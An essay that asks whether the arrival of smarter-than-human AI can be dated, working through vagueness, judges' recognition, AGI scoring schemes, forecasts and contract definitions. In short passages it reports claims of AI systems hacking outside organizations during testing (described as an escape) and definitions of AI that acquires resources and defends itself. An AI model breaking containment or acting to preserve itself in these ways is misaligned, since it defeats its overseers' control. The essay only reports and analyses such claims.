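If actual recognition is part of the event, the date is firmer, but it depends on matters that have little to do with intelligence. The company in the example could delay the singularity by holding back a press release. It is also hard to see how people could be wrong about whether the event had happened. *Relative Superintelligence* (Pesce, 2026), an essay that Pesce says the AI system Claude drafted from his notes, recalls ELIZA, a simple 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its users knew it was a program and still credited it with understanding.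 If belief were enough, even a program like ELIZA could bring about the singularity, provided enough people believed it was smarter than humans. A supporter of the proposal can require the belief to be correct, but then something other than the belief has to make it correct, and the question of when that happened remains.

If the event is dated by what observers could recognise, its date no longer depends on press releases. A system is recognisable as smarter than human if suitable observers, in stated conditions, would correctly judge that it is. The conditions matter because someone with an afternoon and a keyboard might see nothing special in a system that a team with a year and a laboratory would find extraordinary. If the observers had unlimited time, all the evidence and perfect judgment, their verdict would match the truth by definition, so "ideal observers would call it smarter" would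 add nothing to "it is smarter". Even these observers would hesitate over a borderline case, unless there is a hidden line that they could somehow see, because more information about what the system can do wouldn't help.

Agreement in hindsight is often very good evidence that an event happened, because by then people know the consequences. Making that agreement part of the definition of the event is much stranger. Whether something happened in 2032 would then depend on what historians think in 2060, and if they changed their minds in 2090, the date of the event would change. Most people who say we'll know the event only in hindsight probably just mean that nobody will have enough evidence until later. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the greyscale objection.

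The proposal could therefore answer the objection only if recognition is part of the event. The judges' verdicts would then have to provide the sharp line that the systems themselves seem to lack.

### Verdicts based on appearance

If recognition is part of the event, "smarter than human" becomes something like a colour word. Wright (1975), in *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates*, calls colour words observational, because anyone who can tell a thing's colour can do so just by looking. If two patches look exactly alike, either both are red or neither is.

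This rule causes serious trouble because looking alike isn't transitive. A can look the same as B, and B the same as C, even though A and C look different. Dummett (1975), in *Wang's Paradox*, argues that a word governed by this rule can't be used consistently in such cases.

Suppose a group of people scores 100 on some scale of ability, and each new AI system scores 1 point more than the last. Judges notice only differences of at least 3 points.

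| System's score | Next to the previous system, it looks | Next to the people, it looks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | The same | The same |
| 101 | The same | The same |
| 102 | The same | The same |
| 103 | The same | Smarter |
| 104 | The same | Smarter |

The judges can see that the system scoring 103 is smarter than the people. They can't tell it apart from the one scoring 102, so under the rule, the one scoring 102 is smarter too, and so are the ones scoring 101 and 100. But the system scoring 100 is exactly as able as the people. If the judges keep applying the rule down the series, they'll have to call a spelling checker smarter than human.

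Dummett concluded that the use of such words is "intrinsically incoherent". He thought people don't normally reach the contradiction because they don't apply the rule enough times.

One of Dummett's own examples suggests a way out. He imagines a clock whose minute hand jumps by 6 minutes of arc every second (a minute of arc is a sixtieth of a degree), watched by someone who can't detect a movement of less than 24 minutes of arc. For the first three seconds, the hand still seems to be where it started. After four, it has visibly moved, although it looked no different from one second to the next. Dummett points out that it is therefore a mistake to reason that if the hand hasn't visibly moved after some number of seconds, it won't have done so after one more, because this fails between the third second and the fourth.

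In the same way, "looks smarter than these people to these judges" has a definite first case, the system scoring 103. The judges contradict themselves only if they also insist that systems that look alike must receive the same verdict. They have good reason not to insist on this, because they can tell the systems scoring 102 and 103 apart indirectly, since only the second looks smarter than the people. Dummett credits the philosopher Nelson Goodman with the corresponding point about colour, that two patches that match each other have the same shade only if they also match all the same other patches.

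This seems to solve the problem only if the judges have an exact and unchanging threshold of 3 points. It also doesn't address Wright's other reasons for tolerance, some of which have nothing to do with how things look.

### Why the word might need to be tolerant

Wright considers the possibility that a word is vague only because people haven't finished deciding where it applies. Two neighbouring countries may agree to have a border without having agreed where it lies. It wouldn't follow that a traveller in one country can always take another step towards the other without leaving the first. Similarly, people may never have decided how many grains make a heap, but that doesn't mean they have decided that one grain never makes the difference.

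He thinks this comparison is wrong for many words, because a sharp line would make them unfit for their uses. Nobody could obey an order to pour out a heap of sand if doing so required counting the grains. People learn "yellow" from samples and have to remember what the samples looked like, so the word would be useless if applying it depended on differences too slight to remember.

Wright's example of "child" is the most relevant to machines. We expect things of adults that we don't expect of children, and it would be unfair to base large differences in rights and duties on a difference in age of one heartbeat. We also explain changes in people's behaviour by saying that they have become adolescents. Wright argues that this would explain nothing if some adolescents were practically the same as some children.

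"Smarter than human" plays a similar role in theories of the singularity, where its arrival is supposed to explain why history changes course. A step between two nearly identical systems, such as 499 and 500, can't explain that. So even if a panel of judges could draw an exact line, no exact line would provide the explanation people wanted from it.

But someone who uses the phrase to date an event also wants a cutoff. Beall describes the general conflict in *Vague Intensions*: "Utility demands cutoffs; Tolerance prohibits cutoffs." Utility is his term for the way vague words mark real distinctions and help people describe the world truly.

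Wright argued that if the rules for a word include tolerance, then using it correctly can't consist entirely of following its rules. On his view, people can still use vague words successfully. He compared speakers to public-spirited citizens under a tax system with loopholes. The system works partly because people choose not to exploit them.

### Putting it to a vote

Real judges don't share an exact threshold. Some are more perceptive than others, some want a larger margin before they will say "smarter", and the same person might give a different answer next week. We can use this variation to repair the proposal. Suppose 100 judges go through the series separately, and each switches once from "not smarter" to "smarter".

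| System's score | Judges who call it smarter than human |
|---|---|
| 101 | 5 |
| 102 | 18 |
| 103 | 37 |
| 104 | 56 |
| 105 | 71 |
| 106 | 91 |
| 107 | 100 |

The system scoring 104 is the first to win a majority. If the judges record their votes as the systems appear, the event has a definite date, and nobody needs to claim that the systems scoring 103 and 104 differ in any important way.

But the date depends on how many votes the organizers require. The system scoring 105 is the first to win a two-thirds majority, and the one scoring 107 is the first to win every vote. If developers release one system a year, requiring unanimity instead of a simple majority delays the event by three years. The date also depends on who the judges are. If ten of the 56 who chose "smarter" at 104 were replaced by sceptics who held out until 107, only 46 judges would vote for the system scoring 104, and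 the majority would come a year later.

A vote would average out the judges' errors if they were guessing the weight of an ox, because the ox has a weight. In a borderline case, there may be no correct answer for the vote to approximate. Wright's *'Wang's Paradox'* (2007) argues that competent use of vague words is "in a certain sense, unprincipled". If so, a judge who switches at 103 doesn't need a reason for choosing 103 over 104 and isn't making a mistake. The vote is then an exact count of reactions, but nothing about the systems determines whose reactions to count or how many are enough.

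### Judging a mind above one's own

These judges could at least tell that a much better system was better. This is harder to assume when the system is better than the judges.

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines testing chess programs in 1970, when the best of them could win some tournaments but couldn't challenge a grandmaster. Grandmasters could have graded the programs' moves. This would have worked well for decades, because programs that played more like grandmasters were better. By the late 1990s it would have stopped working, and some years later the grades would have been meaningless, because grandmasters would have marked down moves that were too good for them to understand.

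The same thing can happen wherever human experts supply the correct answers. Suppose experts review 1,000 medical scans and correctly identify 100 as showing cancer, but another 50 show cancers too faint for any person to see. Program A copies the experts perfectly, while program B finds all 150 cancers. If examiners use the experts' answers, A scores 1,000 out of 1,000 and B scores 950, so the better program looks worse. If the 50 patients fall ill a year later and someone goes back to check, the scores are reversed. Manheim doubts that anyone would check. He is more worried about treatment, because doctors who reject a program's strange but excellent advice will never find out whether it would have helped the patient.

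Manheim uses "superhuman" to mean far better than the best people, and part of his argument depends on that. A grandmaster who keeps losing to a program knows that it is better than he is, even if he can't tell by how much. For a threshold event, he only needs to know that it is better. But tests with human answer keys fail at the threshold itself, because if the best people and the best machines all get full marks, the test can't show which is ahead.

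In *The Flat Curve Society* (June 2026), the programmer Steve Yegge describes two related limits. He notes that some people already couldn't tell two of Anthropic's models apart, although one was considerably more capable. One possible reason is what he calls the demand horizon. If all your problems are easy, both models solve them, so you can't tell which is better. This is simple to fix with harder problems. Yegge keeps a collection of projects that no model has yet completed and tries them on each new one.

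The other limit, which he calls the discernment horizon, depends on the hardest answer you can judge. Beyond it, you can't tell whether the model is right. Yegge compares this to interviewing a job candidate who claims expertise in a field you know nothing about and may be a charlatan. Everyone has such a horizon. He writes that "Superhuman means unverifiable", and he believes that at some level of ability no living person could check a model's work.

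If that were true, recognition could never date the event, because the evidence would run out just as the event took place.

### A proof that nobody can know?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) claim in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They base this on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation.

Rice's theorem builds on Alan Turing's proof that no single procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose someone had an infallible test for superintelligence. Take any program, T, and write a new program that first runs T and then, if T stops, behaves superintelligently. The new program is superintelligent if and only if T stops, so the test would reveal whether T stops, whatever T was. Turing showed that no procedure can do this. Rice's theorem generalizes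 this reasoning to any property of a program's input and output that some programs have and others lack.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the conclusion. He points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but people may still be able to get the right answer about a particular one. Dating the first smarter-than-human system requires judging only the systems that people actually build, not every possible program.

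Fox's main objection is that the theorem applies only to properties that depend entirely on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. He suspects that intelligence also depends on speed. He suggests that if ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, however good the answers were. The program built from T produces nothing until T stops, which might take a billion years, and few people would call a machine that slow superintelligent. If speed counts, T's stopping no longer guarantees that the new program is superintelligent, so the proof fails.

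Fox concludes that whether a general test exists remains an open question until someone defines intelligence formally, and he admits that the role of speed is only a conjecture. But his criticism is enough to refute the supposed proof that recognition is impossible. Even if no test works for all possible programs, anyone can give a particular machine a finite list of questions and a time limit. The practical difficulty is knowing how to mark the answers, as Manheim and Yegge describe.

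### Checking work that one could not do

A weaker mind can sometimes recognise a stronger one because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 2,021, but they could check 43 and 47 in a minute.

Games are the clearest case. A spectator who barely knows the rules of chess can count wins. If a program and a champion were equally strong and there were no draws, the program would have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of winning 70 or more games out of 100. Manheim accepts that competition solves the problem for chess, because testers can rank programs by having them play one another long after people are no longer useful opponents.

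Similarly, a mathematical proof may take a genius to find, but a competent mathematician can check it line by line, and a simple program can check it if it is written in a suitable formal language. For this reason, Manheim expects us to know when machines become superhuman at mathematics. A weaker judge can also assess a stronger forecaster, because a person who has no idea how a machine forecasts harvests can still compare its forecasts with the harvests.

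So the claim that superhuman means unverifiable is too strong, and some of the evidence for superhuman ability counts against it. Pesce takes up Yegge's idea and distinguishes relative superintelligence, which is superhuman in one field, from actual superintelligence, which is superhuman in all of them. His example of the relative kind is an AI model that found thousands of security flaws in software that people had been reviewing for decades. This is impressive because an engineer can confirm each flaw once someone points it out.

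Pesce thinks actual superintelligence would be different, because people who used a stronger system to check a weaker one would then need a still stronger one to check the checker, and so on without end. This argument assumes that a checker must be cleverer than what it checks. The factors of 2,021 show that it needn't be, at least for some tasks.

The tasks people can check may also not be typical. It is much easier to see who won a game than who gave the better advice about a marriage or a foreign policy. A machine could surpass humans at the checkable tasks many years before or after it surpassed them at the others. Judges who relied on what they could check would be dating only when the machine surpassed humans at the checkable tasks, and they would still need a way to weigh the abilities they had checked against one another and against the ones they hadn't.

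### The failure of prediction as a sign

Vinge's own observer definition places the event at the point where prediction fails. Observers would only have to notice that their predictions had stopped working, and wouldn't have to judge the new mind.

Several writers criticized this idea in a set of comments on Vinge's essay in 1998. Hanson, who also doubted the runaway, thought the future would get gradually harder to foresee, as it always has, rather than disappear beyond a sharp horizon. Vinge had compared humans facing their successors to goldfish facing humans. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly, whereas people can and already know a good deal about many possible kinds of mind. He added that groups of people understand things that no individual does, so the limits of one brain don't determine what humanity can understand.

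Alexander Chislenko, another of the commentators, observed that every prediction needs someone to make it. Most people had never tried to understand how technology and society were changing, so he thought that for them the point had already arrived. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon", partly because a horizon depends on where the observer is standing and keeps moving. On this view, the singularity can be dated only for a particular observer.

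Michael Nielsen, a physicist, asked what "unpredictable" was supposed to mean. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who followed the polls could give it a very high probability. Nielsen therefore took prediction to mean judging some possible futures more likely than others. In that sense, people can predict some things about even the most advanced minds. Such minds very probably won't be able to send signals faster than light, because that would allow them to communicate with the past.

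Nielsen's account makes predictability a matter of degree, which brings back the problem that Vinge's marker might have avoided. A forecaster who gives the right outcome a probability of 0.9 one year might give it 0.8 a few years later and 0.6 after that. The forecasts eventually become too poor to be useful, but there is no obvious point at which this happens. If forecasters instead measured how far ahead they can predict, and that distance shrank from ten years to five and then to two and a half, they would still have to decide how short it must be to mark the event.

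Failed predictions are also poor evidence of intelligence. A fair roulette wheel is unpredictable but has no intelligence. Some outcomes also remain predictable when a superior mind is involved. A beginner playing a grandmaster has little idea what the next move will be but can be almost sure who will win. Observers who recognise a stronger player do so largely because their predictions of who will win keep coming true.

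### The dispute of 2026

Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes how observers publicly disagreed in 2026 about whether the event had happened. To support his claim, Musk cited AI systems that had hacked into outside organizations and solved open problems in mathematics. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested only that we are in the early stages.

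The psychologist Gary Marcus called the idea that AI had passed this point "laughable". Following Good, he takes the singularity to require a step beyond machines that can do anything an expert can do. He and the AI researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks that a machine would have to do as well as the best human experts just to count as artificial general intelligence. The tasks include writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar and making a discovery good enough for a Nobel Prize.

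Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, was unimpressed by the hacking. He blamed people for failing to seal off the systems during testing, and accused the AI companies of talking nonsense to keep up the hype. He agreed that AI was slowly starting to do much of the work of improving AI, but added that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age.

Crowcroft's criticism weakens Musk's evidence but doesn't settle the matter, because a low fence makes an escape less impressive without showing how high the escapee could have jumped. The mathematical results don't depend on the fence. They are strong evidence of mathematical ability, but Marcus could accept all of them and still say that they fall far short of Good's definition.

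The disputants are largely applying different definitions to the same developments in AI. If actual recognition is part of the event, the event has happened for Musk and not for Marcus, and no fact about AI would show whose judgment to count. Musk and Altman are also not neutral judges, since they run companies that benefit from the claim that it has happened.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, holds that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight, because every point on an exponential curve looks like a turning point to someone standing on it, with a flat stretch behind and a steep climb ahead. If the ability of machines doubled every year, the coming year would always add as much as all the previous years combined. This would be as true in 2006 as in 2026 or 2046, so feeling that one is at a critical moment is no evidence that one is.

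This is a good argument against trusting the feeling, but it also causes problems for hindsight. Someone in 2056 looking back along the same curve would see both 2026 and 2046 in the flat part, because the shape of an exponential curve doesn't mark any point as special. Hindsight helps only because it brings other information, such as whether the growth continued and what it did to the world. Seth does want that information, since he thinks the singularity has to "be good at everything and change everything", and people can judge whether everything has changed only after it has had time to do so. But then his view fits a definition based on consequences better than one based on the first smarter-than-human system.

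### When the judges change their standards

Seth also notes that what it takes to convince people changes. He was discussing the Turing test, which a machine passes by persuading a person, in typed conversation, that it is human. Researchers have claimed for years that machines can pass, yet few people now treat passing as proof of intelligence. Seth calls the test a measure of human gullibility, and therefore a moving benchmark.

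A moving standard can greatly change the date. Suppose machines score 90 and gain 2 points a year. If the judges require a score of 100 to say "smarter than human", they'll say it in five years. If the required score rises by 1 point a year, they'll say it in ten. If it rises by 2 points a year, they'll never say it, however capable the machines become.

A judge who drops a bad test is correcting a mistake, so not every change of this kind is moving the goalposts. Typed conversation shows only a small part of what a mind can do, and people may have learned from the machines that passed that the test was easier than Turing's readers had supposed. The charge is fair when a judge replaces each test as soon as a machine passes it and can't say what was wrong with the old one. Outsiders can find it hard to tell these cases apart, which is a reason to ask judges for their standards in advance.

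Historians will have standards of their own. If they are used to machines far more capable than those of 2026, they may think it absurd that anyone found the early ones impressive, and so may date the event later than people did at the time. Or they may notice abilities that everyone missed and date it earlier.

### Latest and earliest dates

If a historian places the crossing between two safe dates, recognition helps more with the later one. Suppose that in March 2031 a system beats the best human in every field on an agreed list, and that judges can check all the results. By that standard, a smarter-than-human system existed no later than March 2031. An earlier system might have done as well if anyone had tested it, so the crossing may have happened earlier.

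Earliest possible dates are harder to establish, because a system that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. The testers may have asked in the wrong way, marked a good answer wrong or given the system too little time. Failure to recognise smarter-than-human intelligence in a spelling checker is good evidence that it is absent, but such failures become weaker evidence as systems approach the human level.

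That leaves a gap of years between the earliest and latest dates. Better tests will shorten the gap if the systems in between are clear cases that nobody has tested properly, but not if they are borderline cases. Judges who are still unsure often can't tell which kind of case they are looking at.

The recognition is much easier to date, because there is a record of the day on which the fifty-first of 100 named judges changed their mind. That date may be more useful to a historian who wants to explain why governments passed laws or investors panicked in a particular month, because people act on what they believe about machines, whether or not they are right.

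## The proposal to fix the line by decision

Defining adulthood in law poses the same problem as defining a threshold event. People become fit to vote or sign a contract gradually, but most countries treat them as adults from their eighteenth birthday. Lawmakers had to choose a line because the ordinary meaning of "adult" didn't supply one.

People could treat "smarter than human" in the same way, admitting that the phrase is vague and stipulating a line. For example, they could declare that the event happens when a system first scores 90 on a certain test. The sorites argument has no force against such a definition, because a system that scores 89 falls short and one that scores 90 doesn't, however alike they are. But choosing a line worth having is much harder than inventing one.

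### Scores and grades

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers one of the most detailed scored definitions. Under it, a system is an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper has more than thirty authors, including Gary Marcus, who later said it was laughable to claim that the singularity had arrived.

They start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on human test results. It divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into many narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues turn it into ten domains worth 10 points each, with tasks adapted from tests for people. A system that scores 100 is an AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

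| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The paper accepts that other weights would be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20 points and the other domains shared the remaining 40 equally, GPT-5 would score about 74. If storing memories counted for 20 and the other domains shared the remaining 80, it would score about 51.

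However, the weights don't affect when a system reaches 100, because that requires full marks in every domain. The definition therefore avoids having to weigh strengths against weaknesses, but it also lets a trivial weakness delay the event. One of the 100 points is for using a pointer, and a sample task is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. A system that could do everything else on the list would not be an AGI until it could use a pointer too.

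Lowering the pass mark to 90 would solve that problem but create a worse one. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90 with no ability to store long-term memories, a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing a system's scores in all ten domains as well as its total.

The pass mark is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100 requires mastering everything on the list, so many adults with college degrees would presumably fail.

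*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of competing definitions of AGI, credits this approach for fixing its domains in advance, so that nobody can quietly drop the ones a system fails after seeing its results. But the audit also finds that the definition leaves unclear whether a system qualifies if it can do every task when a tester asks it to but never starts anything on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave the marking to human graders, who may reach different totals, so their threshold is harder to check than an eighteenth birthday, which a birth certificate settles.

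An earlier scheme from Google DeepMind, *Levels of AGI* by Morris and colleagues, draws several lines instead of one. In the summary given by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a general system is "Competent" if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues put the leading chatbots of the time at a lower level, "Emerging". They judge a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, explains that legal or ethical obstacles might keep a capable system from being deployed.

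These levels make it easier for people to say which line they mean. But a system's level can depend on what "most" means. Imagine a system that performs at the 92nd percentile on 60 per cent of tasks and at the 40th on the rest. It is Expert if "most" means more than half, but not even Competent if "most" means at least four-fifths.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme classes every system as either narrow or general, and they propose five levels of generality instead. Their proposal is more informative but requires drawing more lines. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, note that the scheme also leaves open which tasks should count.

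A percentile is exact only if someone has tested the people it ranks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up, says that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance and proposes a framework for making them. Until someone makes those comparisons, the score that marks "the 90th percentile of skilled adults" will often be a guess.

### A line far past the doubtful cases

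Genewein and colleagues place superintelligence so far above human level that it is well past the borderline cases of "smarter than human". In the same way, you can be sure you have left a town by driving for another hour, without finding the last house.

They ask the reader to imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. A superintelligence would reliably outperform such a group, and perhaps work ten times faster. If the group had 30,000 members, the system would have to outdo 300,000 years of expert work in one year. The restriction to 2010 technology stops the human standard from rising as people's tools improve.

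This line is vague too, because 29,999 experts are as good a standard as 30,000. But the vagueness does little harm here, because Genewein and colleagues ask how AI might get from human level to something far beyond it, and their answers don't depend on exactly where "far beyond" begins.

However, the line comes too late for many other purposes. A system that only matched human experts in every field would fall short of it, but could still put most experts out of work. If a government waited for superintelligence in this sense before passing any laws, most of the changes it was worried about might already have happened. Nobody could run the comparison directly either, since it would take tens of thousands of experts willing to work for ten years without recent technology.

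*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) offers a margin that people could actually calculate. At its highest level, a system must beat groups of experts in every family of tasks by a statistically significant amount, as well as show sustained self-improvement and meet some other conditions. The margin for each family is:

m = (system's average score − experts' average score) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

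Here n is the number of tasks in the family, and s is the standard deviation across tasks of the difference between the system's score and the experts' score. The suggested minimum for m is 2.

Suppose the system averages 73, the experts average 70 and s is 20. With 100 tasks, m is 3 ÷ (20 ÷ 10) = 1.5, so the system fails. With 400 tasks and the same averages, m is 3 ÷ (20 ÷ 20) = 3, so it passes, although it is no better than before. The formula measures how confident testers can be that the system is ahead, not how far ahead it is, so even a tiny lead would pass with enough tasks. It is a good way to avoid mistaking luck for ability, but it doesn't put the line far above the human level.

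### Separate lines for separate abilities

A health ministry that fears an engineered epidemic needs to know whether a system can help someone make a dangerous virus, not whether the system is smarter than human.

Much of the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies before superintelligence arrives. Superintelligence is the paper's main subject, but the terrorist threats it describes come from AI that is good at hacking or virology, which might exist much earlier. To keep these abilities from terrorists, it recommends that governments track advanced chips, companies protect their models from theft, and developers build in safeguards against misuse.

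*A Definition of AGI* lists several such abilities. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. "Cyberwarfare AI" could carry out sophisticated attacks on power grids or financial systems. "Self-Sustaining AI" could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself. "Recursive AI" could do all the work of developing markedly better AI without human input, and "Replacement AI" would make human labour economically obsolete. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some of these could come before AGI and others after it.

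Lines of this kind handle one problem better than a general threshold does. Wright argued that a word can't explain a change if it separates cases that are practically the same, and "smarter than human" seems to do that at its edge. If terrorists used an AI system to start an epidemic, its skill at virology would help explain what happened, and knowing whether it was also smarter than human would add nothing to the explanation.

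Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues reach a similar view by a different argument in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They think the term "AGI" gives a false impression that researchers agree on what they are trying to build, and they want the field to pursue many specific goals instead.

But the named abilities are vague as well. Some cyberattacks are borderline cases of "sophisticated", and some new models are borderline cases of "markedly more advanced". And if AI systems cross the lines for hacking, virology and AI research in different years, there is no longer a single event, and nothing in the list determines which crossing was the turning point.

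A list can also leave out a danger that nobody has thought of. *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges that some future weapons may be "unknown unknowns", so it keeps a general idea of superintelligence alongside the particular threats. It argues that states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI. States would therefore have to judge when an ordinary project has turned into such a bid, which is another vague boundary. The paper recommends that states communicate in advance how they would escalate.

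### Acting while the answer is in doubt

A vague line is much easier to use with a rule about what to do in doubtful cases. OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, its Preparedness Framework, sorts models into levels of risk, with "Critical" the highest. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached that level for hacking (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, August 2026). It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, and on 1 September it designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

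Suppose that, in the series of 1,000 systems, "Critical" clearly doesn't apply up to system 400 and clearly applies from system 600. A company that waits until it is sure will take precautions at about system 600. One that acts as soon as it can't rule the level out will start at about system 400. Neither company has to say where between 400 and 600 the line falls.

Under the rule, the company also doesn't need to work out why its testers are unsure. They may not have tried enough attacks, or they may know exactly what the model can do but find that "Critical" doesn't clearly apply. The precautions are the same either way, so they can begin while testing continues.

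When a case is in doubt, a rule should risk the less serious mistake. If precautions cost $10 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss should the model prove as dangerous as feared, they are worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 1 per cent. Criminal courts, by contrast, do not convict when there is reasonable doubt, because most people think it worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go.

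In a borderline case, there may be no fact about whether the model is "really" Critical, and so nothing to assign a probability to. But the company can directly estimate what attackers could do with the model, and the loss depends on that, not on whether the model is called Critical.

The rule is itself vague, because nobody can rule anything out with complete certainty. Taken literally, it might apply to a very ordinary program, so someone has to decide how much doubt is enough. In this case, the company that would lose money from a delay made that decision. The two dates also show only when OpenAI made its judgments, and Astra may have had the ability well before either.

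### How far the choice moves the date

Forecasts give some idea of how much the choice of line matters. The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known questions about general AI. The easier one, about "weakly general AI", requires a single system with several unrelated abilities, including learning to play the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one, about the "first general AI system", also requires the robotics skill to assemble a detailed model car from instructions.

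The Forecasting Research Institute uses a stricter standard in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). AGI has to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events.

| Question | Forecasters | Forecast |
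|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | About 1,800 users | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | About 1,900 users | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Superforecasters | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Experts | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The Metaculus forecasts are from late July 2026. The four-year gap between them is probably mostly due to their different definitions, since both come from users of the same site at the same time. The superforecasters and the experts used the same definition, so the three-year gap between them is a difference of opinion.

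The 18-year gap between the forecast on the harder Metaculus question and the experts' forecast is more difficult to interpret, because the two forecasts are based on different definitions and come from different people. Suppose Ann expects a system to pass an easy test in 2028 and a hard one in 2032, while Ben expects 2035 and 2050. If Ann publishes only her date for the easy test and Ben only his for the hard one, they will seem to disagree by 22 years, although they disagree by seven years about the easy test and 18 about the hard one. We can find this out only by asking both people both questions.

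The Institute's figures also need adjusting before they are compared with the others. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the median date, assuming this happens, was 2050. This implies roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80), so the overall median must be later. The forecast also depends partly on how easily the panel can be convinced that AGI exists.

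A loose enough definition can put the date in the past. According to Fletcher and Khan, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI included the claim that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. People can disagree about that claim while agreeing completely about what GPT-4 could do and when OpenAI released it, so their disagreement may be only about what "AGI" means.

### Lines in contracts and official documents

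For years, a great deal of money depended on a line of this kind. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that is hard to apply in a legal dispute.

Leaked documents showed that the companies had a more exact test, which required OpenAI's systems to generate $100 billion in profits. Fletcher and Khan find even this hazy, because it is unclear what it would mean for the AI itself to generate a profit. It is also a poor measure of intelligence. A company could reach the figure by selling a modest product to a billion people, and a brilliant system given away for free would never reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly note that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

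The clause also gave the two companies opposite incentives. *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on jasmi.news, notes that OpenAI could free itself by declaring AGI early. Microsoft, however, would benefit if the declaration came late. Fletcher and Khan think a threshold like this can reward delay, vagueness about what a system can do, and gradual changes in the definition. A panel of independent experts was a sensible safeguard against a self-serving declaration, but the experts would still have needed to know what to look for.

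The companies eventually abandoned the line. After a renegotiation in October 2025, Microsoft kept its rights until 2032. In April 2026 they removed the clause, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, however far the technology advances. The Brazilian magazine Exame adds, in *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. The companies replaced a question about ability with a date, as lawmakers did with adulthood. However, 2032 isn't meant as a guide to anything about AI, while an eighteenth birthday is at least a rough guide to maturity.

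The United States government has used a much looser official definition. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The change applies to websites, reports, letters and other executive branch documents, but not to the wording of statutes, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

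For now, the order gives "super intelligence" the definition that federal law already had for artificial intelligence, according to Gulf News in *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. That definition covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue goals people set. It probably includes programs that recommend films, which would mean that superintelligence has existed for decades.

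The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to consider. The definition is supposed to reflect the "continuously advancing technological frontier", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump mandates 'super intelligence' replace 'AI' in US government*. A definition that moved with the frontier might be useful for deciding which systems to regulate each year, but we couldn't use it to date the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, because some system has always been at the frontier.

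A proposal from OpenAI has the opposite problem, because it uses an exact scale but doesn't say where on it the line falls. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

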